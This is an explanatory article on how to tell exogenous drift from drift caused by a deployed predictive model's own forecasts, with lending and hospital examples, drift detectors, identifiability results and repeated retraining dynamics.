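# Telling exogenous drift from self-induced drift in deployed predictive models

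## Two reasons why a deployed model loses accuracy

A predictive model is a formula fitted to past cases and applied to new ones. Banks use such models to forecast which borrowers will default, hospitals to forecast which patients will soon be readmitted, and police forces to forecast where crimes will happen. A model is deployed once an organisation acts on its forecasts, and its accuracy often falls over time. The world may have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, or people may have changed it by acting on the model's forecasts.

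A lender might use a model to forecast the chance that a borrower defaults (stops repaying) within six months. On past loans, the model forecasts 75 defaults per thousand, which is about the number recorded. The lender then uses the forecasts to set interest rates, charging more to borrowers with a higher forecast chance of default. A year later, the model still forecasts 75 defaults per thousand loans, but the lender counts 95.

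A recession would explain this. Borrowers lost jobs or hours, and some of them would have stopped paying whatever their interest rate. But the higher rates would explain it too. They raised monthly payments, and some of the people the model marked as risky may have defaulted because of that, though they would have coped at the old rate. In both cases, the lender's chart shows observed defaults rising above predicted defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the formal study of forecasts that influence their own targets, starts from a simplified example of such a bank.

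### Drift and its two causes

Drift is any change over time in a deployed model's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between them. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. If X is the inputs (such as income, debts and payment history) and Y is the outcome (such as default or not), drift has occurred when the joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, differs between two dates.

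Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), either factor can change. If only P(X) changes, the lender has a different mix of applicants, but an applicant with a given income and debts is as likely to default as before. If P(Y | X) changes, an applicant with the same income and debts now has a different risk of default, so the old forecast is wrong. Many papers call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" or "covariate shift", and a change in P(Y | X) "real drift" or "concept shift".

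The two can have opposite effects, as they did in American mortgages after the 2008 financial crisis. Among borrowers with a FICO score (a widely used US credit score) below 706, the raw default rate fell because banks had tightened their rules, and the low-score applicants they still approved were less risky than earlier ones. Yet *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) found that 2.77% of this group defaulted in 2010, while a model fitted to pre-crisis loans predicted 2.4%. The bad economy had raised the risk of any given borrower, but the better mix of borrowers hid this in the raw default rate.

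Sorting drift in this way does not identify its cause. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives card fraud as an example of a field where the inputs and the relation change together, listing holiday shopping alongside fraudsters who switch tactics. Holiday shopping happens whether or not a fraud model is deployed, but the fraudsters may be switching tactics because a model caught them.

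Exogenous drift would have happened even if nobody had deployed the model, while self-induced drift comes from reactions to the model's predictions. Either can show up in the inputs or in the relation between the inputs and the outcome.

Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened if the lender had not used the model, which nobody observes. Without the model, the lender would usually still have had some way of setting rates. Loan officers or an older scorecard set them before, and those decisions had effects too. The fair comparison is with whatever the lender would have used instead. The two drifts can also interact, so their effects don't simply add. In a recession, an extra forty dollars a month may cause a household to default when it could have paid in a good year. Under the definitions above, that default is self-induced because it would not have happened without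 the model's rate, but it would not have happened without the recession either.

Lenders try to measure the exogenous part. Upstart (2026), a US lending marketplace that uses AI models, publishes an index of how far the economy alone raises defaults on its loans. The figure for November 2026 was 1.53, meaning 53% more defaults than in a normal economy. Upstart reports that the index has been above 1.0 since early 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in 2024. According to Upstart's *Leaders in Lending*, the index estimates how delinquency would differ between periods if a lender kept lending to the same group of people, using a fixed reference model for the comparison. The index is Upstart's own estimate, and a high value would excuse some of the company's losses. Unless the calculation also holds fixed the interest rates those borrowers are charged, it will count defaults caused by high rates as effects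 of the economy.

Papers use different terms for the two kinds of drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls exogenous drift "intrinsic" and self-induced drift "performative". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses "exogenous" and "endogenous". In intensive care medicine, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses "model drift" for self-induced drift only. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it refers to utterances such as "I promise" that perform an act rather than describe one.

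Economists discussed the idea that a prediction can change what it predicts long before machine learning researchers did. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it is meant to describe.

Barboza and colleagues use "exogenous" and "endogenous" differently, to describe where drift arises in a causal diagram. They call drift exogenous when it starts in a variable with no causes inside the diagram, and endogenous when the way one variable acts on another changes. A patient's growing resistance to a drug would be endogenous in their sense, even if no predictive model were involved.

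### Three routes by which a model disturbs its own data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and identified five ways a decision can affect the system that made it. Three routes account for most cases, and lending has an example of each.

**The prediction changes the outcome.** In the standard case, a lender uses a default forecast to set a borrower's interest rate, and a higher rate makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention forecasting default for a given interest rate as a possible fix. The rate is then an input, so a new pricing rule changes the inputs but may leave their relation to default intact. This works only if past loans show how a higher rate affects a borrower, not just which borrowers got higher rates.

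**People change their features in response.** Features are the inputs that describe a person. An applicant who knows or guesses how the score works may open several credit lines to look better on paper without becoming more able to repay. Pagan and colleagues distinguish such gaming from real improvement, comparing a student who prepares for an entrance exam without becoming better qualified with one who learns the subject. Both kinds of change make the inputs drift, but gaming also changes how the inputs relate to the outcome, since a long list of credit lines now predicts repayment less well. Real improvement may leave that relation unchanged.

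People can also respond by leaving. If speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and from then on the recordings come mostly from native speakers.

**The model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.** A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Hiring software produces evidence about the people the firm hired, and a predictive policing system produces evidence about crime in the districts where it sent patrols. Pagan and colleagues describe the decision as a gate that lets a person's inputs and outcome into the data set only when the decision is positive. Outcomes with such gaps are called selective labels.

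This last route changes only the records. Suppose the lender tightens its cut-off and rejects the riskiest fifth of its applicants. The default rate in its books drops and its next model is trained on lower-risk borrowers, though the applicants are as creditworthy as they were the week before. This effect would disappear if the lender could add every applicant's outcome to the data, whether or not it approved the loan.

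### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's predictions change the data that the operator later uses to score or retrain it. A forecast that alters an outcome does not create a loop unless the operator uses that outcome for scoring or retraining.

The loop is self-fulfilling if the change makes the prediction more likely to come true, and self-defeating if it makes the prediction less likely to come true. The lender's surcharge is self-fulfilling. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a self-defeating loop in which a navigation system recommends a small road as the fastest way home from a concert, and so many people take it that it is no longer the fastest. In medicine, self-defeating loops can be desirable. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with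 fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure does not fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

A self-defeating loop thus leaves errors for people to find, whereas a self-fulfilling loop can improve the model's performance figures. In the lender example, suppose the model predicts a 5% risk of default for half of the borrowers and 10% for the other half, which averages to the forecast of 75 per thousand. These predictions are correct while everyone pays the same rate. Once the riskier half starts to pay more, 14% of it defaults, while the safer half stays at 5%, so the average rises to 95 per thousand.

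The AUC is the common measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In this invented example, the AUC rises from 0.59 to 0.63 because the surcharge widened the gap that the model had predicted.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove the general point for a simple medical setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital used to treat all of them alike. If it now treats only the high-risk group, and the treatment makes the bad outcome likelier in every group, the AUC cannot fall. The authors think such treatments uncommon in medicine, where a trial usually comes first. An interest surcharge fits the condition rather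 well.

Withholding a good treatment has the same effect. In their hypothetical but realistic example, a hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors better than it did before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish more generally between "learning", where a model reaches a low error by fitting the data as they are, and "steering", where its deployment pushes the data towards a distribution on which its error is smaller.

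*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* covers cases where a prediction changes how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. Suppose doctors stop treatment because of a bleak forecast, and the patient would have died anyway. The model's accuracy is the same as if treatment had continued, but nobody finds out whether the treatment could have worked. So good accuracy does not show that a model has no influence.

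Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, is somewhat more informative. It shows that the lender's riskier half defaults at 14% against a forecast of 10%, but an ordinary downturn also produces such a mismatch. FICO, which sells the score, says that the odds of repayment at a given score shift substantially through the economic cycle, mostly from causes outside the score, while the score keeps ranking borrowers well. An independent study, *Credit Scores* (2024), reports a broadly similar pattern, though the ranking weakened slightly. The Gini coefficient of the conventional score (twice the AUC, minus one) fell from above 0.7 to about 0.69 in early 2011, after the Great Recession, and then recovered to 0.72. A steady ranking with inaccurate probabilities is therefore compatible with either exogenous or self-induced drift.

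### Faults that look like drift

Some apparent drift is neither exogenous nor self-induced in any useful sense, and broken data is the most common case. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with engineers who run models in production. Their most frequent data problem was missing, incomplete or corrupted data, which caused sharp drops in performance. They worried surprisingly little about slow, natural drift. Outside suppliers also change how they deliver data without regard to the models that use it, according to *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023). If a credit bureau starts sending a zero where it used to send a blank, a lender's forecasts may jump overnight even though its borrowers haven't changed. If this happens in the month of a launch, the jump will look like an effect of the launch.

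Seasons also cause confusion, because a dip in accuracy that happens every winter looks new if the model was deployed the previous spring. Statistical alarms don't help much. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) warns that with thousands of features and seasonal changes, these tests may miss a real shift or go off so often that people ignore them.

Late outcomes can also look like drift. If the lender counts every loan that has not yet failed as good, its newest loans always look safe and get worse as they age. A plot of their failure rate from the launch date therefore bends upwards even without drift. The delay can be long. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) simulates a credit deployment in which the outcomes the lender would need to recalibrate its model arrive two years after the model ships.

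### Why the cause decides the remedy

*What Changed?* (2026) argues that a model should be retrained when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. When the mix of inputs has changed, it recommends reweighting the old data or collecting more, because retraining then wastes labelled outcomes and can make calibration worse. The cause of a shift matters at least as much as its type, but Perdomo and colleagues observe that people retrain in response to every kind of shift, whatever the cause.

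If a recession lies behind the lender's 95 defaults per thousand, retraining on recent loans is sensible. The forecasts rise to match the economy as it now is. If the rates lie behind them, the retrained model puts the riskier half at 14%, the lender raises their rate again, and more of them default. The next round of retraining starts from there. (The theory of this cycle goes under the name of repeated risk minimization; it may settle down or it may not.)

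Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in a hypothetical intensive care unit that denies an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient, the unit withholds the machine, and the patient dies. After recalibration on such records, the model predicts 0% for the next similar patient.

By contrast, refitting the sepsis model would lower its forecasts for the people who need the warning, because its apparent false alarms are patients whom the warnings saved. Where the decisions have only left cases out of the records, refitting on the same records cannot recover those cases, so the lender needs outcomes for people like those it turned away.

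The opposite misdiagnosis also costs money. If a lender blames its own surcharge for defaults that a recession caused, and cuts the rate for its riskier borrowers, it charges them less just when they are most likely to default.

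## What the records of a deployed model can and cannot show

The lender has plenty of data for investigating why more borrowers defaulted than its model forecast. For each loan, it knows the applicant's income, debts and payment history, the date, and whether the borrower repaid. A careful lender will also have kept the forecast. Monitoring software that uses these records is good at detecting that something changed, and some of it can identify which variables changed, but finding the cause is much harder.

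### Alarms that watch the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one of the standard alarms, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, and it needs only the running share of wrong answers, p. After i cases, the standard deviation of p is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p and s from the point where their sum was lowest. It warns when p + s climbs to the stored p plus two stored standard deviations, and it declares drift at three. The operator then trains a new model on the cases that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats it as a false alarm.

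Suppose a fraud model got 100 of its first 1,000 cases wrong, and this was its best performance so far. The stored error rate is 10%, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and the warning and drift thresholds are about 11.9% and 12.8%. If the model starts getting one case in five wrong, DDM issues a warning after roughly 110 more cases and declares drift after roughly 240. The new model can then learn from the roughly 130 cases that arrived between the warning and the declaration.

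ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", compares recent data with older data. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) counts it among the most popular alarms of this type. As *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes it, ADWIN keeps a window of the model's recent errors and, after every new case, compares the average error in an older part of the window with the average in a newer part. It signals drift if the two averages differ by more than a threshold derived from the Hoeffding bound, a theorem that limits how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the true average by chance. The more cases each part contains, the lower the threshold.

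Both alarms work on a time-ordered list of errors that does not record their causes. A recession and a surcharge could produce the same list, and so trigger the same alarm on the same day. Gower-Winter and colleagues make this objection to drift detectors in general. They propose instead to override some of the model's predictions on a fixed schedule and observe how the data change in response, and they tested this method against drift detectors.

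DDM also misses self-fulfilling loops that lower the error rate, because it reacts only to rising errors and stores the lower rate as its new standard. ADWIN does react to a fall in the error rate, but few operators will investigate an improvement.

The alarms can still be useful for their intended job, which is to pick the data for retraining. Gama and colleagues tried DDM on Australian electricity prices from 1996 to 1998. A model trained on the stretch of data that DDM selected got 10.4% of the last day's cases wrong, against 18.7% for a model trained on everything. They wrote that they did not know when, or whether, drift occurred in these data. They knew from the market's history that it had expanded into neighbouring regions during those years, but they could not have learned this from the prediction errors.

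### Attributing the fall to particular variables

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, go further and divide a change in performance among the parts of the data that changed. Their method uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into pieces, each the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. In the simplest lending graph, the applicant's features X affect default Y, and the pieces are P(X) and P(Y | X). The method reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones in only some of the pieces, which gives an estimate of what the model's error would have been if only those pieces had changed.

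Suppose the lender's error score was 0.060 at launch and is 0.090 a year later. Changing only the mix of applicants would have raised the score to 0.065, and changing only the relation between features and default would have raised it to 0.075. The change in applicants adds 0.005 if counted first and 0.015 if counted last. Zhang and colleagues average each change's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. Here the method attributes 0.010 of the rise to the change in applicants and the remaining 0.020 to the change in the relation.

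In one of their tests, the researchers trained a model on data from Midwestern hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age contributed to the rise in error. The method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise to age. Adding older patients to the training data improved performance in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining on data from both regions did.

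The hospital needed more old patients in its training data whatever the reason they were missing, so knowing what had changed was enough. The lender is in a worse position, because a recession and its own surcharge both change P(Y | X). If the method attributes two thirds of the performance loss to a change in P(Y | X), the lender has narrowed its search but still doesn't know whether the recession or the surcharge caused that change.

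The method also depends on causal knowledge that the data do not contain. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with two cases. In one, X causes Y and the average of X moves. In the other, Y causes X and the average of Y moves by the same amount. A given linear model loses the same amount of accuracy in both, but the loss should be attributed to X in the first case and to Y in the second. Ordinary data, however plentiful, generally cannot establish whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so someone has to supply the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the data include every variable in the system.

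If the lender added its own interest rate to the graph, as a variable between the features and default, the method might assign some of the damage to a change in how the lender sets rates, which would be evidence of self-induced drift. But the state of the economy is not in the loan file, so its effect would still appear as an unexplained change in the relation between features, rate and default. The reweighting also works only if the old data include every kind of case found in the new data. If the lender charged everyone the same rate before it had a model, its old records contain no risky borrowers who paid a surcharge, so the method has nothing to reweight.

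### Why the forecast hides its own effect

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied this difficulty in general form. Their causal diagram has three variables: the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. One arrow runs from X to Y, because income and debts affect repayment directly. Another runs from X to Ŷ, because the model computes its prediction from the features. The third runs from Ŷ to Y, and it represents the effect of the prediction, in the lender's case through the interest rate. It follows that

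P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Ŷ) · P(Ŷ | X),

where the sum runs over all the predictions the model might make (an integral, if predictions are continuous). The term P(Y | X, Ŷ) describes how applicants with given features fare under a given prediction. The term P(Ŷ | X) is the deployed model itself. If the lender replaces the model, P(Y | X) changes, even when every borrower responds to a given rate just as before.

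Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, derive the same result with a decision in place of the prediction. In their invented example, low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and about an 81% chance with one. If the lender approves 30% of them, about 45% of all these applicants end up owning a home. If a new model leads the lender to approve 80%, about 71% do. Homeownership rises even though neither the population nor its response to loans has drifted.

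To separate the two arrows that lead to Y, the lender would need to know what the default rate among applicants of type x would be if it set their forecast to ŷ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write this as M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], where "do" means that somebody sets the value rather than just observing it. Unlike P(Y | X), this function stays the same when the model changes. They call M identifiable if only one of the functions their assumptions allow fits the records.

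Most deployed models are deterministic, so they always give the same prediction for the same features, and the records contain only one forecast for each type of applicant. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in this case, without further assumptions, M is not identifiable. The problem resembles a regression on two perfectly correlated variables, where the data cannot separate their effects. More data of the same kind don't help, because every additional applicant of type x has the same forecast.

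### Two worlds with the same records

For example, suppose a lender's model forecasts a default risk of x for an applicant of type x. In world A, forecasts have no effect, and applicants of type x default at rate x. In world B, the default rate is half x plus half the forecast, so half of the outcome comes from how the lender treats the applicant. Since the forecast equals x, the default rate in world B is also x. The two worlds produce identical records, the model is perfectly calibrated in both, and no drift alarm would go off in either.

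Now the lender changes its model and forecasts 0.1 for everyone.

| Applicant's type x | Default rate in both worlds while the forecast is x | World A after the switch | World B after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Making the switch and seeing whether defaults fall may not tell the lender which world it is in. Suppose it is in world A and the economy recovers in the month of the switch, halving whatever part of each applicant's risk lies above 0.1. Applicants of type 0.3 now default at a rate of 0.2 and those of type 0.2 at a rate of 0.15, just as in world B. The two worlds' records therefore also match after the switch, even though the drift in world A is entirely exogenous.

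A lender with several old models in its archive still can't separate the effect of its forecasts from the effect of the economy using those records alone. The records contain different forecasts for the same type of applicant, but the forecasts come from different dates, and the economy also changed between those dates. The lender needs a comparison in which the forecast varies and the economy does not, which is why cut-offs and staggered launch dates are useful.

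Comparing the outcomes of people with high and low forecasts also does not show whether the forecasts affect outcomes. In world A, applicants with a forecast of 0.3 default three times as often as those with a forecast of 0.1, although the forecasts have no effect on outcomes. The model or human expert based the predictions on the features, so the groups differed before anyone acted on a forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives this as the reason a test on logged predictions is not sufficient.

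### How large the error can get

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also work out what it costs to ignore the effect. They assume that the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction, where α is the feedback strength (0.5 in world B). An analyst fits a model on data collected while one predictor was in use, without recording its predictions, and then applies the fitted model after another predictor has replaced it. The extrapolation loss is the resulting increase in average error. If the fitted model matched its training data exactly, then

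(μ/2) · α² · d² ≤ extrapolation loss ≤ (γ/2) · α² · d².

Here d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, and μ and γ are constants that describe how sharply the error measure curves. For squared error both equal 2, so the loss is exactly α²d². In world B, the forecast for applicants of type 0.3 dropped by 0.2, so d² is 0.04 for them and the loss is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. This equals the squared gap between the rate of 0.3 expected from the old data and the 0.2 that occurs. The calculation treats the outcome as a rate and ignores random variation among individual borrowers.

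Because both terms are squared, a lender that doubles the size of a model change can expect four times the loss. The lower bound means better fitting cannot avoid this loss. It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the new predictions match the old ones. A lender that never changes its model will therefore see no loss from feedback, however strong, and might mistake years of steady accuracy for proof that its forecasts are harmless.

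### When the records are enough

Despite the negative result, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which records of features, predictions and outcomes identify the effect. Each condition breaks the link between the features and the predictions in some way.

Random predictions do this most directly. If the lender adds noise to its forecasts, some applicants of type 0.3 get a forecast of 0.2 and others 0.4. Both groups default at a rate of 0.30 in world A, but at 0.25 and 0.35 respectively in world B. The records then support conclusions about any new model whose predictions the old one could have made, by chance, for the same applicants. Some systems already add such noise, for example to protect privacy. Lenders mostly do not, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues remark that regulation would keep a lender from assigning interest rates at random. They mention other possible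 sources of randomness, such as chance in the decision that follows the prediction or errors in measuring the features, but an analyst must know more about how the data arose to use them.

The overparameterization condition requires the model to be more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose that default would rise linearly with debt if the forecast had no effect, and that the forecast is a curved function of debt. Any curve in the observed default rates must then come from the forecast's effect, and the size of the curve shows how strong that effect is. If the forecast were also linear in debt, many different splits between debt's direct effect and the forecast's effect would fit the data equally well.

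This is the least reassuring of the conditions, at least in credit. The analyst has to know that the direct relation is a straight line (or belongs to some other limited family), and the records cannot confirm this because a curved direct relation would produce the same data. The condition also fails if the forecast has learned the direct relation perfectly, so identification depends on the model being imperfect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make the same point, crediting "natural inaccuracies and particularities of prediction problems" for their positive results. They argue that there is no reason to expect the effect of a prediction to have the same shape as the effect of the features. That is plausible, but a lender would have to base its pricing on it.

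A model with discrete outputs sorts applicants into a few grades, or into yes and no. If the lender rounds its forecasts to the nearest tenth, an applicant of type 0.249 gets a forecast of 0.2 and one of type 0.251 gets 0.3. The two applicants are almost identical, but in world B the second defaults about five percentage points more often, a jump that does not occur in world A. The lender can identify this effect from the records only near the boundary, unless it assumes that a given forecast shifts the outcome by the same amount for everybody.

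Where one of the conditions holds, the analyst can fit an ordinary model that includes the forecast as an input. Such a model would help with the lender's question. If it implies that a switch of forecasts should lower defaults among applicants of type 0.3 to 0.20, but the lender observes 0.26, something other than the switch must explain the extra 0.06. It may be a worsening economy, or the way the economy and the new rates combine.

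### How the researchers tested the conditions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took the features of 195,665 people from Californian census data and simulated their incomes, with a known effect of the prediction on income. They collected training data under one predictor and tested under a very different one, fitted to shuffled incomes. They compared models that used the first predictor's output as an input with models that left it out.

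When the deployed predictor was linear and deterministic, a model that included its predictions as an input did worse than one that left them out. The model with predictions attributed the entire outcome to them and none to the features, so it failed under the new predictor however weak the true effect was. An analyst who inspected this model would conclude that the predictions alone determined the outcome. The error of the model without predictions grew with the feedback strength, as the bounds imply. Once the researchers added noise, made the predictor more complex or rounded its output to four values, the model that used the predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor. With 200,000 training cases, even small amounts of noise were enough.

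They also tested the effect of assuming the wrong form for the relation, using two census datasets and a public credit-scoring dataset in which the outcome is serious delinquency within two years. Including the predictions still helped in most cases. It hurt slightly when the feedback was very weak, probably because a wrongly specified model treats the natural correlation between a good forecast and the outcome as an effect of the forecast. When a lender is trying to tell the two kinds of drift apart, this bias would lead it to blame itself for drift it didn't cause.

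In all these tests the researchers built the feedback into the data. The tests show that the method recovers an effect of the assumed kind from a realistic number of cases, but they don't establish whether any real lender's records meet the conditions. The errors also grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a model in small steps.

### What the analysis assumes

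The most important assumption is that predictions can change outcomes but not the distribution of the features. This excludes gaming and customers who leave, and the analysis does not account for selective labels either. All of these occur in lending, so even a lender with random forecasts could identify only one of the ways its model changes its data.

A further assumption is that one person's forecast does not affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption fails when a navigation system sends a whole concert audience down the same small road, and it fails less severely when borrowers lend each other money. When similar people influence each other, a test that changes one person's forecast at a time will understate the effect of a new model, because replacing the model also changes the forecasts of the people who influence that person.

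The analysis also requires that the model affect outcomes only through its predictions and that the records contain every feature that affects both the prediction and the outcome. Finally, it assumes that all the records come from one unchanging process. If the economy changes while the lender collects its data, the estimated function is a blend of several. Random forecasts still work fairly well in that case, as long as the lender compares applicants from the same month, but comparisons that rely on the shape of the relation do not.

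### Logging every prediction with its outcome

All of these conditions require a record of the predictions. Without one, the analyst has only X and Y, and the loss described above is unavoidable whenever predictions affect outcomes and the model changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues noted in 2022 that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions in use during data collection, and they asked for this practice to change.

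The lender should log the forecast it used for each applicant, along with the features as the model received them, the date, the model version, the rate and the eventual outcome. Saving the old model and recomputing its forecasts later is less reliable, because a credit bureau may have corrected its files in the meantime, and nobody can recompute random noise or a loan officer's decision to override the score. The log should also include applicants who declined the loan when they heard the rate and those the lender refused, each with a forecast and an empty outcome field, so that the lender knows how many outcomes are missing.

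## Why retraining on self-induced drift is repeated risk minimization

Most organisations use records like these mainly for retraining. If the deployed model influenced the recent cases, the retrained model will influence the next ones. Perdomo and colleagues describe this cycle mathematically, so that we can calculate where it leads.

### The distribution map

The analysis starts with the distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights a credit score gives to income and debts. D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model, so a lender choosing between a strict and a lenient model is also choosing between two sets of future data. The map covers every way a model affects its data, which can include costlier loans, applicants who game the score and applicants who give up.

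A loss function ℓ measures how badly a model does on a case, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In ordinary machine learning, the best model is the one with the lowest average loss on a single fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead score each model on the data that its own deployment produces. They call the result its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

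The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A lender cannot read it off its records, because they contain no data from models it never deployed. It can, however, find the model that best fits the data it has:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Repeating this step is called repeated risk minimization (RRM). A stable point is a model that the step leaves unchanged because it already fits the data from its own deployment better than any other model.

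A lender that refits its score every January to the previous year's loans is carrying out repeated risk minimization if the score affected those loans. So is a hospital that refits a risk score on patients it treated according to that score. The match is exact only if the lender has enough loans to find the best-fitting model, uses only loans made under the latest version, and waits until borrowers have finished reacting to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a model.

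The framework assumes that deploying the same model on two different dates produces the same distribution, which excludes exogenous drift. Perdomo and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately, because earlier researchers had allowed for every source of drift at once and had struggled to agree on a common language and objective.

### Retraining that doubles the outcome

The simplest case has one forecast and one outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, studied it in 1954 to find out whether a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a lender makes a single forecast of defaults per hundred loans for all its borrowers and sets its interest rate accordingly. Suppose also that the actual number of defaults per hundred loans is 10 plus half the forecast.

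The lender fits its first model to old loans, which no forecast had influenced, and forecasts 10 defaults per hundred borrowers. It sets the interest rate to match, and 15 default. It retrains, forecasts 15, and sees 17.5 defaults. Its next forecasts are 17.5 and 18.75, and with further retraining they approach 20. That is the stable point, because a forecast of 20 leads to 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 defaults.

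The lender's monitoring chart would make retraining look successful, because the gap between forecast and outcome falls from 5 in the first round to 2.5, then 1.25, and eventually to zero. Over the same rounds, the default rate doubles from 10 to 20.

If the outcome is 10 + b × forecast, where b is the feedback strength (here 0.5), each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by b. A negative b makes the loop self-defeating, for example when the lender responds to a high forecast by offering borrowers easier terms.

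| Forecast after each refit | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 |
| Fifth | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.67 | no limit |

With a feedback strength of −0.5, the forecasts swing above and below 6.67 by shrinking amounts. An operator might mistake the early swings for noise or a volatile market. With a strength of 1.2, each correction changes the default rate by more than the correction itself, so the forecasts keep rising. A default rate cannot exceed 100, so a real response would have to flatten out. The forecasts would then stop at 100, a stable point because everybody defaults, as forecast.

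Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Their theorem does not guarantee that retraining will find that forecast, or that anyone would want it.

### Adding a trend from outside

Suppose the lender has reached the stable forecast of 20, and the economy then starts to add one more default per hundred loans each round. The observed default rate goes from 20 to 21, then 22.5, 24.25 and 26.125. The steps grow from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approach 2, so feedback eventually doubles the apparent drift. In general, an outside trend of c per round produces an observed trend that approaches c/(1 − b). A self-defeating loop with b = −0.5 would therefore eventually hide a third of the outside trend.

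If the lender stopped retraining, defaults would rise by only 1 per round, but the frozen forecast would fall further behind each time. With retraining, the gap between forecast and outcome settles at 2. A manager who judges the model by this gap would keep retraining, even though retraining causes half the rise in defaults.

The lender cannot recover this division from its retraining history. In the first four rounds of the 10-to-20 example, any feedback strength b fits the observed default rates exactly if the outside rate in each round is the observed rate minus b × forecast.

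| Forecast in use | Observed default rate | Outside rate if b = 0 | Outside rate if b = 0.5 | Outside rate if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 10 | 4.75 |
| 18.75 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 10 | 4.4 |

If b is 0, the economy got worse and the forecasts only tracked the decline. If b is 0.5, the economy did not change. If b is 0.8, the economy was improving, but the lender's forecasts pushed defaults up faster than the recovery brought them down. All three values fit the history perfectly, so the lender cannot tell from it even the direction of the exogenous drift. The same limit applies to logs in general.

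The lender can estimate the feedback strength by assuming something about the outside trend. If the outside rate was constant, the feedback strength is the change in defaults divided by the change in the forecast, or 2.5/5 = 0.5. If the outside rate changed at a steady pace, three rounds are enough to solve for both the trend and the feedback strength. But either estimate is reliable only if its assumption holds, and economies seldom change at a steady pace.

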